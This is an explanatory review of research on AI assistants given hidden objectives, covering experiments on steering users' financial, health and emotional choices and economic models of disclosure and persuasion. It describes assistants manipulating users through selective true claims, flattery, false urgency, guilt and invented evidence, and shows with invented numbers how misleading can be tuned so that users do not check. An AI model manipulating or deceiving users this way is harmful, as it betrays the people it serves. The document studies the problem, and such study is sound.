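# How the information available to users affects manipulation by AI assistants

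## What is manipulation by an AI assistant, and what can a user know that bears on it?

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions in conversation. People ask them for facts and for advice, such as which pension to pick, whether a symptom matters, how to vote, or what to say to a friend after a quarrel. Whoever runs an assistant can give it standing instructions that the user never sees, and these can include a goal unrelated to the user's interest. Research on AI manipulation studies how such hidden goals affect people's beliefs and choices. The effect should depend partly on what people already know and what they can find out.

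*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment on choosing between two fund providers for a monthly savings plan. Both funds track the same index and differ only in their fees. Provider A charges a lower commission on each purchase than provider B, but a higher management fee at the end. For a monthly payment x, a commission β and a management fee charged as a fraction α, the final sum is (x − β)(1 − α) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the index.

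An invented example shows how hard this is to judge by eye. A charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 4%, while B charges a commission of 4 and a management fee of 1%. A saver who pays in 50 a month gets 49 × 0.96 = 47.04 with A and 46 × 0.99 = 45.54 with B. Both are multiplied by the same index factor, so A is better whatever the market does. Above 100 a month, B is better, again whatever the market does. If the saver paying in 50 a month asks a chatbot that has been instructed to promote B, the chatbot can accurately say that B has a much lower management fee.

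### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, often for an objective hidden from them. These definitions follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The paper contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the goal is open and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" only for offering reasons that people can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Calling a model "persuasive" therefore means different things depending on who says it.

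Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation, as does *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which points out that a manipulator need not say anything false. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. The remark about B's management fee is of the same type.

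Carroll and colleagues suggest treating software as acting "deliberately" if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They take no position on whether machines have minds. They also warn that the objective need not come from a designer with bad motives. For instance, training that rewards human approval could favour an authoritative tone if the people giving the approval mistake confidence for accuracy. In most of the experiments, the question of whether the system acts deliberately hardly arises, because the researchers wrote the objective into its instructions.

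A harder dispute is whether manipulation must be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls especially influential. Carroll and colleagues lean the same way. On their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, treat an undisclosed objective as critical to manipulation, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

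Plenty of ordinary manipulation is not hidden, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be covert. Guilt trips and nagging, for example, are easy to notice. Defenders of the covert view reply that the manipulator's intention stays hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants. The rival view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and an exaggerated version of subliminal advertising, but a looser reading would also count graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, have given up on finding necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation.

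The choice of definition affects whether experiments can test if warnings work. If manipulation must be covert, a user who learns the assistant's objective is by definition no longer being manipulated, and no experiment could show otherwise. Defining manipulation as weakening the user's reasoning leaves open whether a well-informed user still ends up with the worse fund.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, and on their account every case of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. In the savings experiment, a random draw decides which provider the chatbot promotes, so its hidden instruction is sometimes to promote the better fund. A saver whom it pressures into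 that fund has suffered process harm, even though the choice left them richer.

Process harm and outcome harm need separate measurements. Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by counting how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They measured outcome harm by looking at changes in belief and behaviour, and found that more cues did not reliably come with more changed minds. They call the outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. This caution is justified, because when a participant changes her mind after a conversation that mixed good reasons with pressure, the change alone doesn't show which of them persuaded her.

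### What the user may have or lack

Return to the saver with 50 a month. Four things could protect her, and they are easy to run together.

She might already know something about the subject. Someone who knows that a flat commission is large relative to a small payment will be suspicious of B before doing any arithmetic.

The user might have time to think before she decides. Time isn't information, but it limits how much information she can use. Time pressure is a real limit on how long she has to decide, whereas false urgency is the assistant's claim that she must act tonight when no such deadline exists.

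She might have evidence she can check without relying on the assistant's word, such as the two fee schedules and a calculator, or a quotation in its original source. A source link attached to an answer is not enough on its own, because the linked page may not support the answer. Experimenters sometimes deliberately prevent participants from checking. For one of their tasks, Akbulut and colleagues invented non-profit organisations and forbade participants to leave the browser window, so that nobody could look the organisations up.

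Or she might know the assistant's aim, to varying degrees. She may know only that she is talking to an AI, or that a bank provides it, or that the bank earns money if she picks B, or that the instructions say to promote B. Disclosure can mean telling her any of these. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it are what matter. Even if she knows the aim completely, she knows only that the advice is not disinterested. She still can't tell which fund is worse, because the promoted one may be the good one.

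A user can have some of these protections without the others. A retired fund manager with ten seconds to decide has knowledge but no time. A novice with a free afternoon and both fee schedules has little knowledge but plenty of time, and may well do better. An experiment can test one of the four protections by changing it while holding the others fixed, but experiments on "informed users" in general mostly cannot isolate the effect of any one protection.

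What the assistant knows about the user, usually called personalisation, is a different question. Shen and colleagues varied personalisation separately from the hidden incentive.

### How experiments measure influence

In most of the studies, participants give a rating twice. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 participants choose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rate a statement matched to the hidden incentive from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and rated the statement again. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first, so a move from 40 to 55 is a shift of 15 points. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses the same quantity as a measurable short-term effect of manipulation.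 Because participants give the second rating within minutes of the chat, it is weak evidence of what they will believe a month later.

When Shen and colleagues tested whether automatic manipulation detectors predict human reactions, they used the absolute size of the shift, so a participant who moved away from the advice counted the same as one who moved equally far toward it.

Ratings also change without manipulation, because people reconsider, learn something, or click carelessly, so a study of manipulation needs a control group. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants scenarios with four options each, one suited to the stated need and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated all four on a 10-point scale before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with either a manipulative assistant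 or a neutral one instructed to serve the user. The researchers recorded a negative shift when someone switched to a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, roughly 60% of cases with the manipulative assistant ended in a negative shift, but so did more than a quarter of cases with the neutral one, so manipulation accounts for only part of the 60%. Sabour and colleagues suspect that biases already present in the model influenced the neutral group too.

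An assistant's measured effect depends on what the control group receives, so the same assistant could appear much more influential in one study than in another. Greubel and colleagues compare their chatbot with no advice, and Sabour and colleagues compare theirs with neutral advice. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read one-sided information cards, so the experiments measure what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading.

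Researchers also turn ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues record a belief "flip" when a participant's rating starts on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and ends on the same side. They record "strengthening" when a rating that started neutral or already on the goal's side moves further in that direction. A move from 49 to 51 is therefore a flip, but a move from 10 to 49 is not, even though it is a much larger change.

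None of this shows that the new choice is worse. In Akbulut and colleagues' financial task, people chose between a steady fund and a risky one, and a sensible person might want either. Greubel and colleagues avoid this problem by setting fees that make one provider worse in every possible market, so switching to it is a mistake whatever the saver's taste for risk.

Studies with yes-or-no outcomes compare proportions, and authors report the difference in two main ways. Suppose that 30 of 100 people in a control group choose the worse savings plan, and 50 of 100 do so after talking to a manipulative assistant.

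- The percentage-point difference is 50 − 30 = 20 points.
- The odds ratio compares odds, meaning those who chose the worse plan divided by those who did not. The odds are 50/50 = 1 with the assistant and 30/70 ≈ 0.43 without it, and 1 divided by 0.43 is about 2.3.

An odds ratio of 1.0 means no effect. People here were 1.67 times as likely to choose badly (50% against 30%), even though the odds ratio was 2.3. Converting an odds ratio to percentage points also requires the starting level. If the proportions had been 5% and 25%, the difference would still be 20 points, but the odds ratio would be about 6.3. Greubel and colleagues report percentage points and Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, so comparing their main results requires the underlying proportions.

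### Direct and indirect evidence

In the direct tests described so far, researchers gave an assistant an objective, told it which way to push people, and measured whether they went that way. A much larger literature covers ordinary reliance, meaning whether people follow an assistant that is trying to help them. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), for example, used a model instructed to recommend pension products with high returns and low volatility for the participants' benefit. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 participants in three paid experiments followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional.

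Such studies matter because a manipulator would take advantage of users who follow advice without checking it. When the advice is wrong by accident, the studies measure overreliance, which means following incorrect AI advice. But an honest mistake differs from manipulation in ways that bear on the protections listed above.

An honest assistant isn't trying to steer the user, so it may get a fee wrong in either direction and has no reason to defend the error if the user objects. The manipulative assistant of Sabour and colleagues earned 100 points for steering the user to the hidden target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. It also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. An assistant like that can use the user's objection to decide how to steer them next.

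Manipulation can also be harder to catch by checking than an honest error. A user who looks up a mistaken figure will see that it is wrong, but a manipulative assistant can give only accurate figures, as with B's management fee, and leave out the commission. A study which finds that users catch honest errors by consulting a document may therefore overstate how well the same document protects them against claims that are accurate but selective.

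Honest advice and manipulation are not always easy to separate, because sincere advice can be consistently biased. Greubel and colleagues cite evidence that some human advisers put their own money into the costly products they recommend. An AI model with a bias from its training could also give sincere but biased advice, and a study of its "honest" advice would then be closer to a test of manipulation than intended.

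Direct tests of manipulation don't reproduce the stakes of real decisions, because researchers may not seriously harm participants' finances or health. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical scenarios, and Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements with small bonuses at stake. A participant who could lose a pound has less reason to check what an assistant says, and perhaps less reason to resist it, than a saver with thirty years of contributions ahead of her.

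## Why should being able to check advice limit manipulation?

A user who checks advice may catch a bad recommendation. Being able to check can protect her even if she never does, because an adviser who expects her to catch bad advice gains less by giving it. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers, company managers and prosecutors in mind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two approaches. One assumes that advisers can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify what they say, and the other assumes that they can say anything.

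### Advice that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that the speaker can make at no expense and the listener can't verify. The extreme case is an adviser who gains from a sale whether or not the product suits the customer. If saying "this product suits you" made people buy, the adviser would say it to everybody. The statement would then carry no information, and a customer who understood this would ignore it.

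Most advisers share some interests with the people they advise, so some information gets through. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that this information is coarse. The adviser in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth.

Suppose a client must decide what share of her savings to put into the stock market, and the best share for her is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Her adviser would like every client to invest 10 percentage points more than is best for them, so she can't rely on an exact figure from the adviser. If she took figures at face value, an adviser who knew that 30% was best would say 40%. If she learned to subtract 10 points, the adviser would say 50%.

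The adviser can still truthfully say "low" or "high" if both adviser and client understand that the dividing line is 30%. A client who hears "low" picks the middle of the lower range, 15%, and one who hears "high" picks 65%. When the best share is exactly 30%, the adviser would like 40%, which is 25 points from either choice, so the adviser gains nothing by using the wrong word. With a bias of 20 points, the dividing line has to move down to 10%. With a bias of 25 points or more, no dividing line works, and a rational client learns nothing.

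All of this assumes that the client knows the size of the bias. A client who thinks the adviser is neutral will hear "40%" and invest 40%. A user whose assistant has a hidden objective is in the same position.

### Why silence should count against the adviser

Clients fare much better when they can verify claims. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller who may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples and only the seller knows how many are in it. If the seller labels it "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, she should conclude that the box is empty. Because the seller knows that buyers reason this way, he discloses the true number,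 even if it is low and he has no competitors.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose GPAs are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their GPAs, employers will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing theirs. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too, and so on until nobody benefits from staying silent.

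*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant.

In the earlier example of the saver with 50 a month, the chatbot promoting provider B accurately tells her that B has the lower management fee but leaves out the commission. If she knows that funds charge both fees and that the chatbot has both figures, she should assume that B's commission is high, and she can resist the manipulation without looking anything up.

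This protection holds only under demanding conditions. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". But a saver who has never heard of purchase commissions can't notice when advice fails to mention one. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, say three out of ten. The salesman then reports the three most favourable. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but she learns less than she would from full disclosure.

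Some claims are also too hard to verify in practice. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient might need four years of medical training to understand the doctor's real merits. Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure in such cases, as long as the buyer can observe a breakdown, because rational buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Users rarely have such a guarantee for an AI assistant's advice.

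### When the adviser may simply not know

Silence is harder to interpret if the adviser may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would cost their firms nothing to release. Smith explains the answer that became standard: investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, and a manager with no news can't prove that they have none. Uninformed managers have average prospects, so managers with bad news gain by staying silent and being mistaken for them.

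Adding lost transcripts to Smith's grades example shows how much this changes. Suppose that there are 90 students and 10 of them, chosen at random, have lost their transcripts. Those 10 have an average of 3.0. Among the other 80, the 20 with grades below 2.5 average 2.25. If these 20 stay silent, employers see 30 silent students with an average of

(10 × 3.0 + 20 × 2.25) / 30 = 2.5.

Students above 2.5 therefore disclose their transcripts, and those below it stay silent and are assumed to have a 2.5. Unravelling stops there, even though only one student in nine lacks a transcript and everyone has reasoned correctly. When more students lack transcripts, more of those who have them do better by staying silent.

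AI assistants fit this model well because a user usually can't tell whether an assistant has B's commission in its instructions, could have found it with a search, or has no access to it. Grubb (2011) notes in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* that whether withholding succeeds depends on how likely the audience thinks it is that the sender has something to disclose. An assistant with a reputation for gaps in its knowledge can therefore leave out more without arousing suspicion.

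Independent information helps users detect withholding. According to Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, investors can sometimes work out that managers were withholding information if the investors learn bad news from elsewhere and the managers then release information showing that matters are less bad than feared. Similarly, if the saver finds B's commission herself and the chatbot immediately produces a detailed defence of it, she can infer that the chatbot probably had the figure all along.

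Smith cites research finding that managers forecast bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that some managers want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. These motives could also restrain the company behind an assistant, but only if users or courts eventually discover what it left out.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in the laboratory whether people are as suspicious of silence as the theory requires. In a simple game, senders held private information and receivers had to act on what the senders told them. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld closely matched their stated beliefs about how receivers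 would act, and those beliefs were accurate on average.

The experiment involved no AI assistant or conversation, so it doesn't measure how trusting a chatbot's users are. The game also made suspicion unusually easy, because the sender plainly had something to disclose or withhold. The qualification about feedback matters for the savings case because a player in a laboratory can learn within an hour what silence tends to mean, while a saver may not find out for decades, if ever, that she chose the worse fund.

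### Persuading someone who knows the policy

An adviser can influence even a fully rational listener who knows exactly what the adviser is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an example in which a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge sees that choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly.

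With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does best with a flawed investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in the model she convicts when indifferent. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

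The judge's rationality does limit how many convictions the prosecutor can get, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Here she puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, which averages to the original 30%. If the investigation also pointed to a 31st innocent defendant, guilt would become less likely than innocence and she would acquit everyone. But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She gets 70 out of 100 right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

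Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor can't change or conceal the investigation's findings. This assumption suits an AI assistant better than a human salesman in one respect, because the operator, the company that deploys the assistant, can write one set of instructions for thousands of conversations. But it also suits an assistant badly, because users don't see those instructions, whereas the judge knows how the prosecutor investigates.

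### What a check is worth

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding. It gives the prosecutor's problem to an operator that earns money on every sale, and then lets users check. A product suits 30% of users. A user for whom it is right gains £100 by buying it and any other buyer loses £100. The assistant can tell which users it suits, and users know its policy, meaning how often it recommends the product wrongly. It recommends the product to everyone it suits, and also to some people it doesn't suit, who make up a share m of all users. The chance r that a given recommendation is wrong is therefore

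r = m / (0.3 + m), which rearranges to m = 0.3r / (1 − r).

A user who buys without checking expects to gain 100(1 − r) − 100r = 100 − 200r pounds. This is at least zero when r is at most one half, so m can be as high as 30%. With no checking, the assistant can therefore recommend the product to 60% of users, half of them wrongly, which matches the numbers in the prosecutor example.

Now suppose that a check costs the user c pounds, in money, time or effort, and catches every wrong recommendation. A user who checks buys only if the recommendation is right, so she expects to gain 100(1 − r) − c. Comparing the two options,

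100(1 − r) − c > 100 − 200r exactly when r > c/100.

A user checks the advice when the chance that it is wrong, r, exceeds the cost of checking, c, divided by £100. If users check, the operator sells only to the 30% whom the product suits. It earns more by setting r = c/100, the highest value at which nobody checks. If a check costs £10, r is 0.1, and the share of all users who are sold a product that doesn't suit them is m = 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 3.3%.

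| Cost of a check | Highest chance of error that users accept unchecked | Share of all users the assistant misleads | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 2% | 0.6% | £29.39 |
| £10 | 10% | 3.3% | £26.67 |
| £30 | 30% | 12.9% | £17.14 |
| £50 or more | 50% | 30% | £0 |

With a fully honest assistant, the average gain would be £30, so being able to check for £2 gives users nearly all the benefit of honest advice. Yet nobody in the table ever checks. The ability to check protects users because the operator knows they would check if the assistant misled people more often. A low rate of checking therefore doesn't by itself show that the ability to check is worthless.

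A deadline raises c, because each minute spent checking is worth more when time is short. If a deadline raised c from £2 to £30, the assistant could mislead about 21 times as many people. False urgency could have the same effect if the user believes it. A good source lowers c, for example by putting both fee schedules side by side so that the saver doesn't have to search for them. Experiments are needed to test whether real users respond to deadlines and sources in this way.

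### Checks that miss errors, and users who don't know the policy

The assumption that a check catches every error matters more than it might seem. Suppose that a check costs only £5 but catches just half of the wrong recommendations. A user who checks, and buys if she finds nothing wrong, expects to gain

100(1 − r) − 100 × r/2 − 5 = 95 − 150r.

This is better than buying unchecked once r exceeds 10%, which happens when the assistant misleads more than 3.3% of users, the same threshold as with the perfect £10 check. But the operator now sells more by letting users check, because they will go on checking and buying as long as 95 − 150r is at least zero, which holds up to r = 63.3%. At that level the assistant wrongly recommends the product to m = 0.3 × 0.633 / 0.367 = 51.8% of users. Half of them catch the error and the other half, about 26% of all users, buy a product that doesn't suit them.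 The operator sells to 56% of users, compared with 33% if it avoided checks.

Users now pay for checks, and their average gain is still zero, the same as if they couldn't check. A better check gives them only limited help. If a £5 check catches nine errors out of ten, the operator does best by recommending the product to everyone, which misleads 7% of users. To avoid being checked, it would have had to mislead no more than 1.8%.

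These results assume that the operator loses nothing when a user catches an error. If each user who caught one cost the operator more than about 87% of the profit on a sale, perhaps by leaving for a competitor, the operator would go back to avoiding checks with the half-reliable check. But the example also favors the check by assuming that it misses errors at random. An operator that knows what the check misses can confine the assistant to misleading claims that pass it, such as the accurate one about B's management fee.

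The remaining assumption is that users know the policy. Kamenica (2019), a review of the theory of Bayesian persuasion, describes decision makers "who understand how information is generated". Few users of an AI assistant understand how its recommendations are generated. Suppose that a perfect check costs £10 and that users believe, whatever the assistant does, that 5% of its recommendations are wrong. They expect a check to save them only £5 on average, so they don't check. The operator can then have the assistant recommend the product to everyone, which misleads 70% of users. The average loss across all users, including the 30% who aren't misled, is £40.

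Users who don't know the policy but do know the operator's motive can protect themselves by checking every time. Even if the assistant recommends the product to everyone, checking leaves them with an average gain of £20. However, their checking doesn't protect other users. If half of all users check and the other half trust the 5% figure, an operator that loses nothing when users catch errors will still have the assistant recommend the product to everyone, misleading 35% of them.

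## How far do manipulative assistants move beliefs and choices?

Before speaking to an assistant, participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues had enough information to choose well. They read an imaginary user's request, which gave the user's needs and budget, and descriptions of four options. In the financial scenarios, the user wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or a website for buying clothes. One option met the user's needs within the budget. Another looked like a scam because it was unusually cheap, had few or no reviews, and was available only by pre-order from the supplier's own site. A third cost more than the budget and had features the user hadn't asked for. The fourth was cheap at first but required a subscription that would eventually push the total over the budget.

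In the emotional scenarios, the user had low self-esteem, had quarrelled with a close friend, or had received criticism at work. The good option was to work out specific steps and seek support. The harmful options were to avoid the problem, to vent without trying to solve it, and to blame oneself.

All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had each participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral assistant tried to help the user. The manipulative assistant had the hidden target and points system described earlier. A third assistant had the same target and points system, plus a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, false urgency, guilt trips and invented evidence. Each participant worked through three scenarios with one assistant, for a total of 699 choices across the study.

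| Result of the conversation | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different rates of harmful switching in the financial scenarios from those in the table, at 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The table's figures come from the results text and the supplementary tables, and are almost certainly right. The four possible outcomes for the neutral assistant add up to 100% with the table's figure of 28.3%, but would add up to 107.5% with the abstract's 35.8%.

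A "harmful switch" also includes moving from one harmful option to another, so 61.4% is not the share of people whom the assistant talked out of a good choice. The share of people who ended up with the best option as their top choice is more informative. In the financial scenarios, it was 48% with the neutral assistant and about 15% with each manipulative one. In the emotional scenarios, it was 66% with the neutral assistant and 37% to 40% with the manipulative ones.

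Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate in financial decisions, perhaps because they over-trust AI on matters that seem objective. Their control group suggests a simpler explanation, since more people switched to a harmful option in the financial scenarios even with the neutral assistant. Compared with that assistant, the manipulative one raised the share who switched by 33 percentage points in the financial scenarios and about 30 in the emotional ones. The odds ratio was higher in the emotional scenarios, at about 5, compared with about 4 in the financial ones.

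The manipulative assistant raised users' ratings of the hidden target by about 1.5 points out of ten in both the financial and emotional scenarios. It lowered their ratings of the best option by 0.6 points in the financial scenarios but by less than 0.2 in the emotional ones. The neutral assistant raised ratings of the best option by about a point in both. Much of the harm in the emotional scenarios was therefore that users missed out on good advice.

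Participants also rated their familiarity with each topic and their confidence before the conversation, and neither rating predicted who would make a harmful switch. This is only weak evidence that prior knowledge doesn't help, because self-rated familiarity may not reflect what people actually know, and knowing about fitness trackers in general may not help much with four invented ones. People with lower self-esteem did worse in the financial scenarios, but the researchers tested more than twenty factors, so one such link could easily be due to chance.

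### Opinions and small sums of money

Akbulut and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and mostly asked questions without a right answer. In the policy task, participants considered a public question in their own country, such as whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky technology fund. In the health task, they compared two invented supplements, such as a sleep tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning and another that worked slowly but had few side effects.

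About a third of participants read six one-sided cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with an assistant that had a hidden goal. Under non-explicit steering, the assistant had instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. Under explicit steering, it also had instructions to use manipulative cues such as guilt and fear.

The table gives the share of participants who changed in each condition and, in brackets, the odds ratios relative to the cards. A belief counted as strengthened only if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

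| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
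| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The assistants changed participants' opinions more than their decisions about money. In the finance task, participants could stake an extra bonus, $1 in the American version, on the allocation they had chosen, and talking to an assistant raised the share who did so by 8 to 10 percentage points. In the policy task, they could give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view. The increase there was about 3 points, small enough to be due to chance. Signing a petition was free, and the share who agreed to sign rose from 34% with the cards to about 40% with either assistant.

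In health, the assistant under non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, and the difference was statistically significant. It also produced fewer flips, but that difference was not significant. These results do not necessarily show that people resisted the assistant, because the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective. Of the people who read them, 58% strengthened their initial preference, compared with 17% of those who read the finance cards. This accounts for much of the gap between the odds ratios of 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. In absolute terms, the explicitly steered assistant strengthened more beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%).

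Participants also found the health assistant more repetitive under non-explicit steering, and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the result may not hold for a model with weaker safeguards.

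Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but committed money more often, so a small belief shift doesn't guarantee that people won't commit money. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to an assistant with people who read cards, so they don't show which country's users are easier for an AI to manipulate.

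### Whether users noticed

Most people didn't seem to notice that an assistant was working against them. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 98% of users found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 87% for the manipulative assistant and 79% for the manipulative assistant that also had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 87%, 86% and 76%.

The researchers also counted how many people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when describing their overall impressions. In the financial scenarios, nobody did with the neutral assistant, compared with 5 of 38 people (13%) with the manipulative one and 11 of 38 (29%) with the one that had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, no more than 10% did with any assistant. The groups were small, and some people may have had suspicions they didn't write down, because the question didn't ask about motives.

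Becoming suspicious may not have protected users much. Among users making financial decisions, the assistant with the list of tactics aroused suspicion in about twice as many people as the other manipulative assistant, yet people switched to harmful options at nearly the same rate with both. Users may have become suspicious too late, or they may have doubted the assistant's motives but still found its argument convincing.

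The ratings in the study by Akbulut and colleagues are similarly favourable. In the finance task, people gave both assistants about 3.5 out of 5 for offering a balanced perspective, although both had instructions to argue for one fund. People also gave the assistants 3.8 for making the user's best decision their main priority.

### What tactics add to a hidden objective

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm and that psychological tactics add little. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites their experiment as evidence that assistants can steer people without instructions on which tactics to use. Harmful switching was about as common when the assistant had no list of tactics (61.4%) as when it had one (59.6%), which supports this conclusion.

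However, the experiment tested only whether giving the model a list of tactics makes it more effective, not whether the tactics themselves do. The assistant without the list still had the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities, and GPT-4o could use tactics such as flattery without being given a list.

The assistant with the list also mostly used gentle methods. In nearly half of its replies in the emotional scenarios, it encouraged the user to associate the hidden target with pleasant feelings. In the financial scenarios, it often drew attention away from drawbacks or presented them as benefits. It created false urgency in only 3% of its financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well heavy pressure works.

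The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the financial choices are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the list runs from a decrease in harmful switching of about 15 points to an increase of 11. An interval that accounted for each person making three choices would probably be wider.

In a larger test by Akbulut and colleagues, explicit steering did at least as well as non-explicit steering on all twelve outcomes, but the difference was statistically significant on only three: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. Most of the gaps were a few points or less, but in health 55% of people flipped their beliefs under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering. Participants also rated the explicitly steered health assistant as more knowledgeable and more helpful, so the instructions may have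 worked partly by getting a cautious model to give fuller answers. The assistants also differed in more than their tactics, because only the non-explicitly steered one was instructed not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, 8.8% of replies under non-explicit steering contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues, compared with 30.3% under explicit steering. Yet flips rose only from 46% to 49%.

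One likely reason is that about 70% of replies contained none of these cues, even under explicit steering. Both assistants mostly made an ordinary one-sided case, which may have produced most of the effect (the next section covers persuasion through facts and reasons).

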